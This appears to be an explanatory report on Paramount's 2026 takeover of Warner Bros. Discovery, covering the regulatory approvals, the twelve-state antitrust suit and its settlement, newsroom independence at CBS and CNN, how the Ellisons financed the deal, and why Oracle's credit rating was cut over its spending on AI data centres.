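*Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (Fischer, 2026) reports that every government whose approval the companies needed gave it. This is evidence against the idea that only Trump's friends could have approved the deal. But foreign regulators were judging the effect on their own markets, so their approval is weak evidence of how the deal will affect American cable bills or of who should own CBS News.

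### The federal approvals and the charge of favour

The Department of Justice closed its investigation on 12 June 2026, concluding that the deal was "not likely to result in harm to competition or American consumers". The department did not ask Paramount to sell anything or make any other concession, the Miami Herald reported. The European Union was still investigating then, according to WYSU's *Justice Dept. approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026).

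The investigation had lasted eight months and covered more than two million documents from over 80 people's files, according to *A Merger Plot Twist* by the law firm Weil. Weil noted that, unusually, the department credited the merger with increasing competition, when it could simply have said that it found no harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thought the Justice Department had stopped reviewing mergers in the traditional way. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026), he said it was "just picking winners and losers" and pointed to the Ellisons' closeness to Trump. The Center for American Progress cited reports that senior officials had left out career antitrust staff who raised concerns.

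In December 2025, Trump had also said that CNN should be either included in any deal for WBD or sold separately. Paramount's bid included CNN, but Netflix's did not.

This evidence shows that the president had a preference and that his officials' decision suited it, but not that the preference caused the decision. The reports about career staff are the most specific evidence of favour, but officials can have good reasons to overrule their staff. The department's praise for the merger could mean either that Paramount had argued its case well or that officials were already friendly to the company.

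The FCC had a smaller role than in the 2025 takeover of Paramount, because WBD owned no broadcast stations. But Paramount's CBS stations hold licences, and federal law limits foreign investors to 25% of a station's parent company unless the FCC allows more. Paramount needed an exception because Middle Eastern government funds were investing billions of dollars in the deal. The FCC allowed foreign ownership of up to 49.5%. Fischer noted that the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, is another Trump ally.

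The FCC had let other broadcasters exceed the limit before. The foreign investors were also buying non-voting Class B shares, so they could own almost half of the company without electing any directors. Managers may still listen to investors whose money they might need again.

### The lawsuit by twelve states

State attorneys general can challenge a merger after the federal government has cleared it. On 13 July 2026 twelve of them, all Democrats, sued in federal court in northern California to block the deal. Bonta led the group, which included the attorneys general of New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Washington. They relied on section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition in any line of business, so harm in one market would have been enough.

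The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) defines three markets. The first is wide-release films, which open in at least 600 cinemas and bring in 98% of American box office revenue. The second is a part of the first, films that studios expect to be blockbusters, which the states measured by counting films released in 3,000 or more cinemas. Those films were 15% of releases between 2022 and 2025 but earned 88% of the revenue. The third is basic cable, the channels that cable and satellite companies buy for their standard packages. It includes CNN and MTV but not HBO, the CBS network or streaming services.

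| Market | Merged company's share | Rise in concentration index | Index after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-release films | Over 27% | 359 | 2,074 |
| Expected blockbusters | Over 30% | 445 | 2,427 |
| Basic cable channels | Over 27% | 321 | 2,007 |

The index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. A company with 15% of a market adds 225 and a company with 12% adds 144, for a total of 369. If the two merge, their combined 27% share adds 729, so the index rises by 360, almost exactly the rise the states calculated for wide-release films.

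Under federal guidelines from 2023, which several courts have followed, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. All three markets exceeded both thresholds, so Paramount would have had to rebut the presumption. The margin was small, though, and none of the three would have reached the 2,500 threshold that the guidelines used instead of 1,800 between 2010 and 2023.

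The same arithmetic helps explain why the states left out streaming, where combining shares of 5.8% and 5.0% raises the index by only 58. Fox Business reported that Bonta told the journalist Matthew Belloni the states had settled on "three clean markets" where the law presumed harm.

The states and Paramount gave similar figures for the two companies' combined share of the box office. The states put it at 27% over four years, and Delrahim, for Paramount, put it at about 25% over five. Cinema United, the cinema owners' trade association, had given a figure of 35%, which Delrahim said covered only the first half of 2025.

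Paramount and the states mainly disagreed over which products compete with each other. Paramount treated films, cable and streaming as rivals for the same viewers' time. The states looked at the businesses that buy from the studios, such as cinemas. A cinema cannot replace a new Batman film with a Netflix series, and old films and concerts sell far fewer tickets. The states argued that a company controlling every wide-release film could profitably charge cinemas more, which is the usual test of whether a group of products forms a market. Paramount could answer that cinemas would pass the cost on and customers would stay at home, which limits what any studio can charge. Both effects are real, and a trial would have had to measure them.

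The states' argument about cable was based on blackouts, which happen when a channel owner and a cable company cannot agree on a fee and the owner withdraws its channels. Disney blacked out its channels on YouTube TV for two weeks in 2025. Previously, a cable company that lost Paramount's channels could still offer WBD's. If one owner could withdraw both sets at once, the cable company would probably pay higher fees to avoid a blackout, and its subscribers would probably pay more too.

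The states' best evidence on film output came from Disney's purchase of 20th Century Fox in 2019. The two companies released 112 wide-release films in the four years before the merger, and the combined company released 54 between 2022 and 2025, a fall of 52%. Output from the other major distributors fell by 13%, so the pandemic explains only part of the decline. If Disney and Fox's output had fallen only as much as their rivals' did, they would have released about 97 films, 43 more than they did. Disney's chief executive had also announced deep cuts to Fox's film slate before the pandemic. Still, this is a single merger, and Disney was building its streaming service, Disney+, in the same years, which may account for some of the decline.

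The promise of 30 films a year did not persuade the states. They pointed out that nobody could enforce it and that it did nothing for cable customers. WBD had also missed similar targets, releasing 11 films in cinemas in 2023 and 9 in 2024 after its chief executive had committed to 16 and more than 20. Even if the merged company released 30 films a year, it could spend less on each one or charge cinemas more.

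On 20 July Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín temporarily barred the companies from closing the deal, according to TV Technology's *Paramount Agrees to Pause Warner Bros. Discovery Deal*. Four days later the companies agreed to wait until the court ruled or until 1 June 2027, whichever came first, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026) from the California Attorney General's Office. Waiting was expensive for Paramount because it had promised WBD's shareholders a daily fee, which would have reached about 68 cents a share, or roughly $1.8 billion, by 1 June 2027.

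### The settlement of September 2026

The states and Paramount settled on 21 September, about two weeks before the deal closed. *Paramount Execs Settle with AG Bonta Over Warner Acquisition* (2026) describes the main terms, and MediaPost's *States Settle With Paramount Over Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) covers those on cable fees.

| Subject | What Paramount agreed to |
|---|---|
| Film output | 30 films a year for two years, then 32 a year for three years |
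| Production in the United States | $300 million a year for five years |
| Basic cable fees | Separate negotiations for Paramount's and WBD's channels |
| News | An independent editorial board for CBS News and CNN |
| Training for film workers | $9.5 million a year |

Bonta said that Paramount made only 5% of its films in the United States. If Congress passes a tax credit for film production, that share must rise to 20% for two years and then to 30% for three. If California or New York introduces an uncapped tax incentive, the share must reach at least 40%. At 32 films a year, 40% would be about 13, compared with one or two at the current rate. These larger increases depend on legislators, and taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

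The settlement answers some of the states' objections better than others. It turns the promise of 30 films into an obligation to the states, but adds only two films a year to what Ellison had already offered. Separate cable negotiations should make it harder for the company to threaten to black out all its channels at once, though both negotiating teams will work for the same owner. The film quota does not stop the company from making cheaper films or demanding better terms from cinemas. The $1.5 billion for American production helps film workers, but the lawsuit was mostly about prices and choice.

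David Ellison told staff that the company now had "complete clearance", according to DeFrank (2026), in *David Ellison Says Paramount-WBD Merger Expected to Close in 2 Weeks*. Bonta said the settlement met his concerns about competition but was not "a vote of support" for the merger. Ellison had also resolved a separate legal fight with the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union.

Two days before the settlement, *Ellison's Settlement Squeeze* (Passantino, 2026) reported that at least two states were resisting a deal. Other opponents were angry about the settlement. The campaign group Free Press blamed pressure from billionaires and California's governor in *Attorney General Bonta Caves to Pressure from Billionaires and Gavin Newsom*. Kuttner (2026) asked in *Bonta Gives Up on the Paramount Case* why Bonta would settle a case he was winning. Bonta had won a temporary order and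 a long delay, but neither decided whether the merger was illegal, and he could have lost at trial and come away with nothing.

On the day of the settlement, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said that his state had "wanted and demanded full divestiture of CNN and CBS News" and that he was deeply disappointed (Katz, 2026, *Connecticut AG Says State Wanted Paramount to Sell CNN, CBS News*). His statement was awkward for the other states, which had said their case rested on ordinary competition law and had nothing to do with politics.

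The attorneys general had voiced their worries about news openly, though. Bonta played down a report in June that he wanted Paramount to sell CNN, but added, "We have to be concerned about that" (Knapp, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Downplays Report He's Pushing Paramount to Sell CNN*). Tong warned of dire consequences for "objective and independent news" on the day he sued (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Sues to Block Warner Bros. Paramount Merger*). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, spoke of "unprecedented power and influence over news and entertainment" (WKBW, *New York joins multi-state lawsuit over Warner Bros. and Paramount merger*).

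Connecticut's demands did not match the states' allegations. Selling CNN would have reduced the merged company's share of basic cable, so a court might have ordered it. But the states had deliberately excluded broadcast networks from that market, and selling CBS News would not have remedied any of the harms alleged in their complaint. Tong's demand is good evidence that at least one state had aims beyond competition, but his motives don't affect whether the market shares are correct.

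### What has happened to the newsrooms

CNN has belonged to the Ellisons for only two months, so most of the evidence about how they treat journalists comes from CBS News. In October 2025 Paramount bought The Free Press, a news and opinion site unrelated to the campaign group Free Press, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News, reporting directly to David Ellison. By June 2026 David Ellison's attempt to overhaul "60 Minutes", the network's best-known news programme, was drawing growing scrutiny, according to NBC News' *The fight to stop a Hollywood megamerger is far from over*.

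The best-known dispute came in December 2025, when Weiss withdrew a "60 Minutes" report hours before CBS was due to broadcast it. The report was about Venezuelan men whom the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that the network's lawyers and standards staff had already cleared it, and she called the decision political. Weiss said the report was not ready and needed more from the administration. CBS broadcast it in January 2026.

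Both sides can cite this episode. Editors do hold stories back, and viewers eventually saw this one. But Weiss intervened very late, after the usual checks, in a story that embarrassed the president. Paramount was then bidding for a company whose sale the president's officials would review. The episode is better evidence about the editor David Ellison chose than about any order from him or his father.

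Ellison has spoken mostly about the kind of news he wants. He told CNBC in December 2025 that he hoped to build a news service for the 70% of Americans he places in the political middle. That goal could be commercial, since many viewers distrust the existing networks. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had assured Trump administration officials he would make sweeping changes at CNN. If the report is accurate, he was discussing a newsroom's future with the government that would review his deal, which is hard to reconcile with editorial independence even if the changes are good.

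In 2025 his company promised the FCC that it would present a range of political views and have an ombudsman for complaints of bias. In the 2026 settlement he promised twelve Democratic attorneys general an editorial board to protect CBS News and CNN from interference. These promises could conflict if, for example, the ombudsman found a report biased and the editorial board defended it.

*Ellison's Bonta Blowout* (Darcy, 2026) reports that people inside CNN were already sceptical of the board the day after the settlement. The board's value will depend on who appoints its members and whether they can overrule management. Ordinary corporate checks offer little protection, because David Ellison and Paul Marinelli could already outvote Paramount's other directors before the merger.

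### TikTok and Oracle

Critics sometimes count TikTok among the family's media holdings, though the investor is Oracle rather than the family. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. In December 2025 ByteDance signed an agreement to transfer the business to a new joint venture, according to ICTbusiness' *Larry Ellison Offers Personal Guarantee to Paramount's Warner Bid*. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and other investors took 80.1%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture has its own seven-member board with an American majority, and it controls users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm that chooses what people see.

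Oracle owns 15% of the venture. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, so his indirect share of the venture's value is about 6%, compared with the Ellison family's 42% of Paramount before the WBD deal. David Ellison has no role in the venture. Any profit or loss on the stake belongs to Oracle and all its shareholders.

Oracle has some influence over TikTok beyond its 15% stake, because it stores American users' data and oversees the security of the algorithm. Larry Ellison could try to use that influence, but he would have to act through a public company with other shareholders and, at TikTok, alongside other investors with stakes as large as Oracle's. At Skydance, the family can choose who runs CBS News and CNN without other investors' agreement.

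## Who paid for Warner Bros. Discovery

Most of the cash for Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD) came from lenders and outside investors, not from Larry Ellison's Oracle fortune. Paramount raised about $99 billion for the deal, which closed on 6 October 2026. Lenders supplied a little over half, and investors from outside the Ellison family supplied about 30%. The Ellisons put in about $17 billion, or 17%, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026). Ellison's Oracle shares mattered more as backing for his guarantee than as a source of cash. The guarantee made him responsible for the outside investors' share until they paid it.

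### Where the cash came from and where it went

Paramount sold $47 billion of new Class B shares at $12 each, Ehsan reported. It also borrowed $52 billion, Fischer reported, citing Bloomberg.

| Source of cash | Amount | Use of cash | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Class B shares | $47 billion | WBD's shareholders | $81 billion |
| New bonds and bank loans | $52 billion | Netflix's termination fee | $2.8 billion |
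| | | Buying back WBD bonds | $2.4 billion |
| | | WBD's bank debt, fees and spare cash | About $13 billion |
| Total | $99 billion | Total | $99 billion |

The $47 billion matches the contracts of February 2026. The Ellison trust agreed to buy $46.72 billion of new shares, and RedBird agreed to buy $250 million. The trust also promised to buy enough extra shares to cover the delay fee, which came to about $43 million. These add up to $47.01 billion.

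Paramount had paid Netflix the $2.8 billion fee in February, long before the closing, but the trust's commitment included money for it. At the end of July, Paramount had not yet issued the shares that money would buy, about 233 million at $12 each. Paramount Skydance's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 1.12 billion shares across both classes on that date, hardly more than in February.

The $13 billion in the last row is what remains after the other payments. Most of it probably went to WBD's bank lenders, because Paramount's December 2025 plan included about $17 billion to replace and extend a large WBD loan. The amount may be lower than planned because WBD had repaid some of that loan in the meantime, or because the companies used cash they already had.

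Some of WBD's debt moved to the new company without cash changing hands, through an exchange offer in which bondholders could swap their old bonds for new ones. Paramount Skydance's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) lists 14 series of WBD bonds that qualified, with principal of $12.08 billion and €551 million. Holders of 99.15% of them accepted and received $11.98 billion and €546.5 million of new bonds, according to secwatch.observer's *Skydance completes Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026), an automated summary of the company's 13 October filing.

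The bondholders accepted partly because the new bonds give them a claim on the company's assets, although other secured lenders come first. Holders of another $2.4 billion of WBD bonds sold them back for cash. Together, the two groups held about $15 billion of bonds. The $1.5 billion payment that had complicated the bidding was $100 for every $1,000 of that principal.

The funding roughly matches the reported price. The $99 billion of new cash and the exchanged bonds, worth a little over $12.5 billion, total nearly $112 billion. The enterprise value of nearly $111 billion and Netflix's $2.8 billion total just under $114 billion. Rounding and the companies' own cash could explain the gap of about $2 billion.

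Part of the new borrowing replaced part of WBD's roughly $30 billion of old debt, so adding all of that debt to the $99 billion, for a total of $129 billion, would count some money twice.

Fischer, citing the rating agency Fitch, put Skydance's total debt at $87.5 billion. The new borrowing and the exchanged WBD bonds account for about $65 billion. The remaining $23 billion or so would be Paramount's own borrowing from before the deal and any WBD debt that had not been exchanged or repaid.

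Paramount originally relied on its banks' promise of $54 billion in short-term loans. Before the closing, it replaced at least some of that promise with longer-term debt. Its law firm, Latham & Watkins, described $10 billion of new secured credit from banks and other institutions, and an unsecured credit line, enlarged to $5 billion, that adds to Paramount's debt only when the company draws on it.

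Latham & Watkins called the purchase the largest leveraged buyout in history. In a leveraged buyout, the buyer borrows much of the price and uses the acquired company's earnings to help repay the debt. Lenders provided the largest share of the cash for WBD, and Skydance must repay them.

### Who bought the new shares

Bloomberg estimated the Ellisons' part of the $47 billion, which suggests that the company had not published the figure. The best available breakdown combines that estimate with the December 2025 plan and the February contracts.

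| Investor | Amount | Share of the $47 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison family | About $17 billion | 36% | Bloomberg's estimate |
| State funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | $24 billion | 51% | Plan of December 2025 |
| RedBird | At least $250 million | 0.5% | Contract of February 2026 |
| Other investors | Up to $5.8 billion | 12% | Remainder |

The three state funds in the December plan were Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's L'imad Holding. Their $24 billion is the least certain large figure in the table, because they could have changed their commitments before October. They probably did not change them much, since the December plan called for about $28.9 billion from investors other than the Ellisons, and Bloomberg estimates that those investors provided about $30 billion.

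At $12 each, $47 billion buys about 3.9 billion shares, more than three times as many as Paramount had before the closing. The enlarged company has about 5 billion shares. The Ellisons owned about 42% of the old company, and after spending $17 billion they would own about 37% of the new one, not counting their unused warrants. If the three state funds did invest $24 billion, together they own about 40%, slightly more than the Ellisons. The combined stake of the other shareholders from before the deal, excluding RedBird, fell from about 48% to about 11%.

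The new shares carry no votes, so the sale did not reduce the family's control. The family still controls the 31.5 million voting Class A shares, which are now about 0.6% of all shares.

Fortune (2025) reported that the outside investors in the December bid had also agreed to forgo governance rights, which would include board seats. Regulators would have had more reason to object if foreign governments had held seats on the board of a company that owned CBS and CNN. David Ellison told WBD's board that his partners should reassure it about Paramount's ability to complete the deal.

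On 13 October Skydance compensated existing shareholders for owning a smaller part of the company by giving eligible holders of Class B shares 470.7 million warrants. Each warrant lets its owner buy a new share for $12 until October 2036. In July the company had more than twice as many Class B shares as warrants, but investors other than the Ellisons and RedBird owned only roughly 530 million of those shares, so the two controlling partners probably received few or no warrants.

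The warrants raised no money for the purchase. Skydance would receive about $5.6 billion if their owners used all of them, but nobody has reason to pay $12 a share while the shares trade for less. Skydance's shares fell 22.2% on 14 October, the day after the distribution (Compton, 2026, *Skydance shares plunge after company distributes nearly 471 million warrants*). Some fall was to be expected, because shares bought from then on no longer came with warrants.

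By 21 October the shares were 41% below $12, or about $7.08, according to Ehsan. At that price, the new shares the Ellisons had bought for $17 billion were worth about $10 billion. Those shares came with no warrants to offset the loss, because Skydance had set the list of eligible holders on 5 October, the day before the closing.

### Why Ellison paid less than he guaranteed

WBD could demand the whole guaranteed sum from Larry Ellison, but each dollar that another investor paid reduced the amount he had to provide. His guarantee worked much like that of a parent who signs the lease for a flat that four students share. The parent may be liable for all of the rent, but pays only their own child's quarter if the other three students pay on time.

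Larry Ellison guaranteed much more money than his family invested. In December 2025 he guaranteed $40.4 billion, of which the family planned to invest $11.8 billion. The final guarantee was $45.72 billion, and Bloomberg estimated that the family eventually invested about $17 billion, a little over a third of that amount.

The Ellison family's contribution still grew by about $5.2 billion between December and October, more than four-fifths of the roughly $6.3 billion increase in total equity. Most of the increase came from Paramount's higher price and the fee to Netflix, so outbidding Netflix cost the family much more than the outside investors.

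Ellison could have paid far more if the FCC had kept to the usual 25% limit on foreign ownership. A quarter of Skydance's 5 billion shares would cost about $15 billion at $12 each, so the state funds could not have invested their full $24 billion. Ellison would have had to find other buyers for at least $9 billion of shares or buy them himself. The FCC instead allowed 49.5%, which was enough for the full $24 billion.

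He also had to be ready to pay before he knew the final amount. If an investor had withdrawn in the last week, WBD's shareholders would still have been due their cash at closing. As guarantor, he therefore needed access to much more money than he expected to use, which matters for interpreting the reports about his bank loans.

### Whether the investors needed the guarantee

The outside investors had agreed to take part before Ellison gave his personal guarantee on 22 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Kushner, Apollo, Billionaire Dad Power Hostile Warner Bros. Bid* (2025), published two weeks earlier, reported that state funds were already in the bid, with Ellison and RedBird backing all $40.7 billion of equity. The personal guarantee therefore cannot explain why those funds joined.

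The investors may have been willing to invest even without the trust's promise to cover the whole sum. The seven investors in Paramount's offer of 1 December were ready to put up $37.2 billion, provided that all of them paid. Their readiness is good evidence that they wanted the shares, and the condition suggests that none wanted to be left in a deal that was short of money. Once the trust promised to fill any gap, each investor could commit without depending on the other six.

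WBD needed a guarantee more than the outside investors did. Its board had rejected the trust's promise as too weak, and without Ellison's personal guarantee, WBD would probably not have signed with Paramount. The investors would then have had no deal to invest in.

It is harder to know what the investors would have done if Larry Ellison had not taken part. Paramount had told WBD's bankers in November that the Ellison family would cover all of the equity, so investors could reasonably expect him to support the bid. His own investment may also have reassured them, since he would lose money alongside them if they had overpaid. But Jared Kushner's firm, Affinity Partners, withdrew in December even though the trust had already promised to cover the equity.

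### How the Ellisons raised their part

The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 October 2026 that Larry Ellison had borrowed from banks to help pay for the deal. According to Florou's (2026) account of the story, *Warner Bros.: Πώς βρέθηκαν τα 81 δισ. δολάρια για την εξαγορά*, he increased his credit facilities with five large banks shortly before the deal closed, offering shares in Oracle, Tesla, Paramount and SpaceX as security.

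Ellison first planned to sell about $7.5 billion of Oracle shares, according to Florou, but Oracle announced in September that he had dropped the plan. After nearly $1.8 billion in federal tax, the sale would have left him about $5.7 billion, a third of what the family invested.

Accounts of the Journal's story disagree about the lenders. Ehsan wrote that nobody had made public the lenders' names, the loan amounts or the number of Tesla and SpaceX shares. Florou named JPMorgan, Citigroup, UBS, BNP Paribas and HSBC, and attributed details of the loans to documents filed in California. Madata.GR's *Πώς χρηματοδοτήθηκε η εξαγορά της Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026) also mentioned five banks, and Dobler (2026), in *Ellison verschuldet sich für Warner, statt Oracle-Aktien zu verkaufen*, promised readers the names of the banks behind the loans. These articles all draw on the Journal, so their agreement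 does not confirm its reporting. But Florou's account is more specific, and Ehsan was probably wrong that the lenders' names were not public.

American lenders often file a public notice, known as a financing statement, when they take property as security. It names the borrower and the lender and describes the property, but it does not have to state the loan amount. The California documents were probably financing statements. If so, reporters could have learned from them which banks had claims on which shares without learning how much Ellison had borrowed or how he had spent it.

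Oracle discloses only Ellison's pledges of Oracle shares. In its 2026 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, Oracle reported that Ellison had pledged 413 million of his shares by 21 September, up from 346 million a year earlier. It said the shares secure "personal term loans only used to fund outside personal business ventures". Buying shares in his son's company would fit that description, but so would many other investments, and Oracle did not mention WBD.

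| Link between the Oracle shares and the purchase | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ellison pledged Oracle shares for personal loans | Oracle disclosed it |
| He also pledged Tesla, SpaceX and Paramount shares | The Wall Street Journal reported it, citing filings; the companies had not confirmed it |
| Five named banks lent to him | Florou reported it from the Journal's story |
| The Ellisons invested about $17 billion | Bloomberg estimated it |
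| The loans paid for that investment | The Journal reported it; Oracle's disclosure does not confirm it |

The timing supports the last link. Ellison dropped a planned share sale, expanded his borrowing and then had to provide billions of dollars in cash within weeks. But a credit facility only allows someone to borrow up to a limit, and he also needed money available in case other investors withdrew, so he may have arranged more credit than he used.

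The newly pledged Oracle shares could not have secured the family's whole $17 billion investment. Ellison had pledged another 67 million shares in a year, and Ehsan valued them at $9.2 billion in late September. Banks lend less than the value of the shares they hold as security. If they had lent half, an illustrative figure, those shares would have supported about $4.6 billion of loans, roughly a quarter of the investment.

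The rest could have come from loans against his Tesla, SpaceX and Paramount shares, from unused borrowing capacity on Oracle shares he had already pledged, from further pledges after 21 September, or from cash. Some of it may have been David Ellison's own money, because Bloomberg's estimate covers the whole family. If the Journal is right about the collateral, the part that Larry Ellison borrowed was not backed by Oracle shares alone.

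### Oracle's own money

No public evidence shows that Oracle put its own money into the purchase. Oracle did not guarantee the price, and the loans described in its proxy statement are Ellison's personal debts. Oracle's board told shareholders that he could repay those loans without using the shares he had pledged as collateral.

Oracle pays all its shareholders the same dividend per share, and Ellison receives the most because he owns the most shares. He may have spent some of that money on Skydance, but once Oracle pays a dividend, the money belongs to the shareholder.

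Pledging shares does not take cash out of Oracle either. If Ellison defaulted and a bank sold the shares, Oracle would have different shareholders but no new debt.

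## Why Oracle's credit rating was cut

On 9 July 2026 Standard and Poor's lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest rating above junk, because Oracle was spending far more on AI data centres than the agency had expected. It gave the new rating a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating again soon. Oracle's shares still rose 2.7% that day, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026).

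### From software to data centres

Oracle grew rich on database software, which customers pay for year after year and which costs little to supply. To rent out computing power for AI, however, Oracle must first build or lease a data centre and fill it with chips, and it earns the money back over several years. The rating agency expects this business, called cloud infrastructure, to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% by fiscal 2028, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

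Oracle's fiscal years end on 31 May. The accounts in Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) show how quickly the spending grew:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $18.7 billion | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $6.9 billion | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $11.8 billion | -$0.4 billion | -$23.7 billion |

Oracle still made a profit of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years a company uses it, so profit can stay high while cash runs out. Oracle's capital expenditure equaled 83% of its revenue that year. The cash shortfall would have been about $28 billion if customers had not paid $4.6 billion in advance. Oracle borrowed to cover the shortfall, and its debt rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in twelve months.

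The rating agencies had worried about Oracle's spending for a year, but they underestimated it. In July 2025 Standard and Poor's gave Oracle a negative outlook, a warning that a cut might follow. For fiscal 2026 it then expected slightly positive free cash flow and capital expenditure of almost $27 billion, but Oracle spent about twice that much. In its 2026 report the agency admitted that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required".

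Moody's, another large agency, also moved its outlook on Oracle to negative in July 2025 because it expected high debt and increasingly negative cash flow, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). That September it warned of risks in $300 billion of AI contracts that Oracle had just signed, but did not change the rating, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025).

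### The forecasts behind the decision

Standard and Poor's acted after Oracle told investors how much it would spend in fiscal 2027, which runs to May 2027.

| Forecast for fiscal 2027 | Earlier | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $60 billion | $90 billion to $95 billion |
| Free cash flow | -$24 billion | About -$42 billion |
| Leverage | 4.8 | About 4.5 |

The earlier forecast of -$24 billion happens to be almost the same as Oracle's actual result for fiscal 2026, and news reports sometimes confuse the two. The agency attributed most of the extra spending to new contracts and more expensive components.

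Planned spending rose by up to $35 billion, but the expected deficit grew by only $18 billion because customers had agreed to pay for part of the equipment in advance. Oracle expected up to $25 billion from these payments, which left it to cover about $70 billion itself. The expected deficit of $42 billion therefore implies that the rest of Oracle's operations would bring in about $28 billion, roughly the same as in fiscal 2026.

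Prepayments make Oracle's cash flow look better in the early years than in the later ones. A customer who has paid in advance sends less cash when Oracle delivers the service, but Oracle must still pay for power, staff and rent.

The forecast for leverage, the ratio of debt to yearly earnings, had improved. In February 2026, Oracle had sold $5 billion of convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend until it turns into ordinary shares, and it also planned to sell $20 billion of ordinary shares. But leverage of about 4.5 was still above 4, the most S&P would accept for a BBB rating. Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) reported that S&P expected leverage to stay above 4 for two years. S&P also considered Oracle's business riskier than before because profits were uncertain, competition was changing fast and too much revenue depended on one customer.

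Published figures for Oracle's ratio of debt to earnings differ. Ranganathan, in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, used reported debt and got 4.3. Andrew Chang, the analyst at Standard and Poor's, put the ratio at 3.6 in May and expected it to peak at 4.4. The agency usually subtracts spare cash from debt and adds stock-based pay back to earnings, which probably explains most of the difference between 4.3 and 3.6. By either measure, Oracle had far more debt relative to earnings than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, whose ratios were all below 1.

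### Leases that outlast the customers

Oracle leases many of the data centres it uses. By June 2026 it had signed about $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun and so did not count as debt in its accounts. They start between fiscal 2027 and 2029. The agency probably counts each lease as debt when it begins, at the present value of the rent. PPC Land wrote that the agency added the $260 billion to Oracle's debt, but the agency cannot have added it all at once, because leverage would have been above ten.

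The leases run for 15 to 19 years, while customers sign for five years at most. Chang called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk". If a lease runs for 17 years and the first customer leaves after five, Oracle must find new customers for the other 12, when its chips will be old and prices may have fallen. Spread evenly over the lease terms, the $260 billion comes to between $14 billion and $17 billion of rent a year.

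Oracle warned investors of the same risk in its annual report. It said its leases typically do not match the length and pricing of customers' contracts, and that it might be unable to pass unused space to anyone else on acceptable terms.

Leasing data centres spares Oracle the cost of building them. But as David Gonzales of Moody's told Ranganathan, a company cannot sell or borrow against a data centre it does not own, so leasing leaves Oracle fewer ways to raise cash in an emergency.

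### If OpenAI paid late or not at all

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion contract backlog. This backlog is revenue that customers have agreed to pay but Oracle has not yet earned, so its value depends on their ability to pay. S&P Global described OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle, according to The Decoder.

The contract is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* (Ehsan, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, not much less than Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026. Payments will probably start lower and rise as data centres open. The table uses the average and assumes, for illustration, that half of the new leases serve OpenAI and run for 17 years.

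| What happens | Effect on Oracle's cash |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pays every bill three months late | $15 billion less in the first year, recovered when the contract ends |
| OpenAI stops paying and Oracle finds new tenants at half the price | $30 billion less each year |
| OpenAI stops paying and the capacity stands empty | $60 billion less each year before savings on power and staff, with about $7.6 billion of rent still due |

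Oracle could survive a short delay in OpenAI's payments. It had $31.3 billion of cash at the end of May 2026, so three months without those payments would use up about half of its cash, and six months nearly all of it. Oracle would still have to pay rent, wages and interest.

Renting to new tenants at half the price would do more lasting harm. Oracle hopes for a little over $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, and the lost revenue would cancel almost all of it.

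Even with the capacity empty, Oracle would probably not default at once. At least 73% of its fiscal 2026 revenue came from businesses other than cloud infrastructure. Without the prepayments, its operations produced about $27 billion of cash that year, enough to cover $7.6 billion of extra rent. Repaying the debt it had in May 2026 with the remaining $20 billion or so a year would take more than six years, even if Oracle stopped investing and paid no dividends. A downgrade to junk would be more likely than bankruptcy, at least at first.

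If OpenAI failed soon, Oracle could stop buying chips for unfinished sites and save tens of billions of dollars, but by 2029 Oracle would already have spent that money.

The hardest thing to judge is whether Oracle could find other tenants if OpenAI failed. Demand for computing power was strong in July 2026, and Oracle kept winning contracts even after it began asking for advance payment. But OpenAI is most likely to fail if investors stop funding AI companies, which would also hurt many of the other possible tenants. PPC Land reported that the agency also saw new competitors, since SpaceX had begun leasing computing power to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta might do the same. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic turned out to be a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice.

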